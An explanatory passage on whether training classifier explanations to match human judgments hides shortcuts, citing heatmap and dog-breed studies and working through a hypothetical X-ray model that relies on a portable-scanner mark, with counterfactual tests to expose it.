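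The most direct evidence for the critics comes from heatmaps. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) trained networks to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs, with added shortcuts that often matched the correct label, such as a coloured square in the corner. Some networks were also penalised when their heatmaps highlighted anything outside the clothing. On average, the penalty moved up to 14 percentage points more of the heatmap onto the clothing. But when the shortcut no longer matched the label, accuracy was at most 1.6 percentage points higher than without the penalty.

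Training on images that showed only the clothing worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points, because it removed the shortcut from the input. In one case, a combination of methods reduced reliance on the coloured square and improved the heatmaps, but the heatmaps showed less accurately what affected the output. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanation had shifted toward the clothing more than the model's behaviour had. They relate this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people optimise for it.

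Neighbour explanations differ from heatmaps, and training on similarity judgments changes the representation that the classifier uses. This training might reduce reliance on a shortcut more than a heatmap penalty does, but we shouldn't assume so. Users also may not notice a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw the training images estimated to have influenced the prediction most. Their median rating was 3 out of 5 whether or not the classifier relied on a planted shortcut, and whether or not they had been warned about shortcuts.

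Whether aligned explanations are better depends partly on their purpose. A doctor treating one patient may benefit from seeing a similar past case even if the classifier never used it. Someone deciding whether a hospital should deploy the classifier needs to know what it used. For that purpose, a convincing example that hides a shortcut is worse than a puzzling one, because the strange neighbours that alignment removes are sometimes the only visible sign of a problem.

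### An X-ray model that relies on a scanner mark

In a hypothetical hospital, the sickest patients have their X-rays taken with a portable scanner, which prints a mark in the corner. A classifier trained there represents each X-ray by two numbers: the cloudiness of the lungs, from 0 to 10, and a mark signal, which is 6 if the mark is present and 0 if not. It outputs "pneumonia" if the two numbers add up to more than 7.

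A healthy patient with slightly cloudy lungs (2) has an X-ray on the portable scanner. The score is 2 + 6 − 7 = 1, so the classifier wrongly predicts "pneumonia". The program then searches for the nearest stored pneumonia case. Case A has visibly cloudier lungs (5) and the mark. Case B has mild pneumonia, with lungs much like the patient's (3), and no mark.

The hospital now trains the model on human similarity judgments. People compare lungs and ignore the mark, so training shrinks the mark signal from 6 to 2. The classifier must still classify the training images as before, so its weight on the signal triples, which keeps every score the same.

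| | Distance to A | Distance to B | Example shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 3.0 | 6.1 | A |
| After alignment | 3.0 | 2.2 | B |

Before alignment, a careful radiologist might wonder why the program chose A and notice that both X-rays have the mark. After alignment, the example looks right and no longer provides that clue, but the classifier depends on the mark as much as before. Real training might reduce this dependence, for example because weight decay penalizes the larger weight and so favours relying on the lungs. But the hospital can't tell from the examples whether it has.

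Most of the tests would fail to detect the problem. People would prefer B in a side-by-side comparison, and agreement with human judgments would rise. Accuracy on the hospital's own test images wouldn't change, because the mark is correlated with pneumonia there too. The aligned model would pass the random-weights test, since the examples come from the classifier's own representation. Measuring doctors' decisions when the classifier is wrong could show that they now accept more false alarms, if the test includes enough healthy patients with marks, but it wouldn't show why.

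Changing the mark would expose the cause. If the developer covers it, the patient's score falls from 1 to −5 and the label changes to "healthy". Adebayo and colleagues measure the same thing in the other direction, by adding a suspected cue to images without it:

$$P\big(f(x+\text{mark})=\text{pneumonia}\;\big|\;f(x)\neq\text{pneumonia}\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's label for an unmarked image $x$. In this example, the label of every unmarked X-ray with cloudiness above 1 and below 7 would change to "pneumonia". The result is the same before and after alignment, so alignment improved the example but left the shortcut in place. As a control, the developer should also cover or mark an equally large area elsewhere, in case any edit disturbs the model.

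Comparing scores is an easier way to detect a possible problem. The model's score for case B is 3 + 0 − 7 = −4, so the model would classify its own supporting example as healthy. A program can measure how often the model's prediction for a displayed example differs from that example's stored label, and a rise in that rate after alignment is a reason to investigate.

These checks are easy when someone suspects the mark and can cover it. Differences in contrast between scanners affect the entire image, so they need other tools. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that redraws a patient's X-ray with one attribute changed, such as the viewing direction or the presence of a medical device, and uses the resulting images to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. *RoentMod* (2025)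 describes a similar editing tool and reports that training on a mix of real and edited X-rays reduced shortcut use and improved performance on data from other hospitals. Such training changes both the classifier and its distances, so the developer would then have to retrieve new neighbours and repeat the tests.
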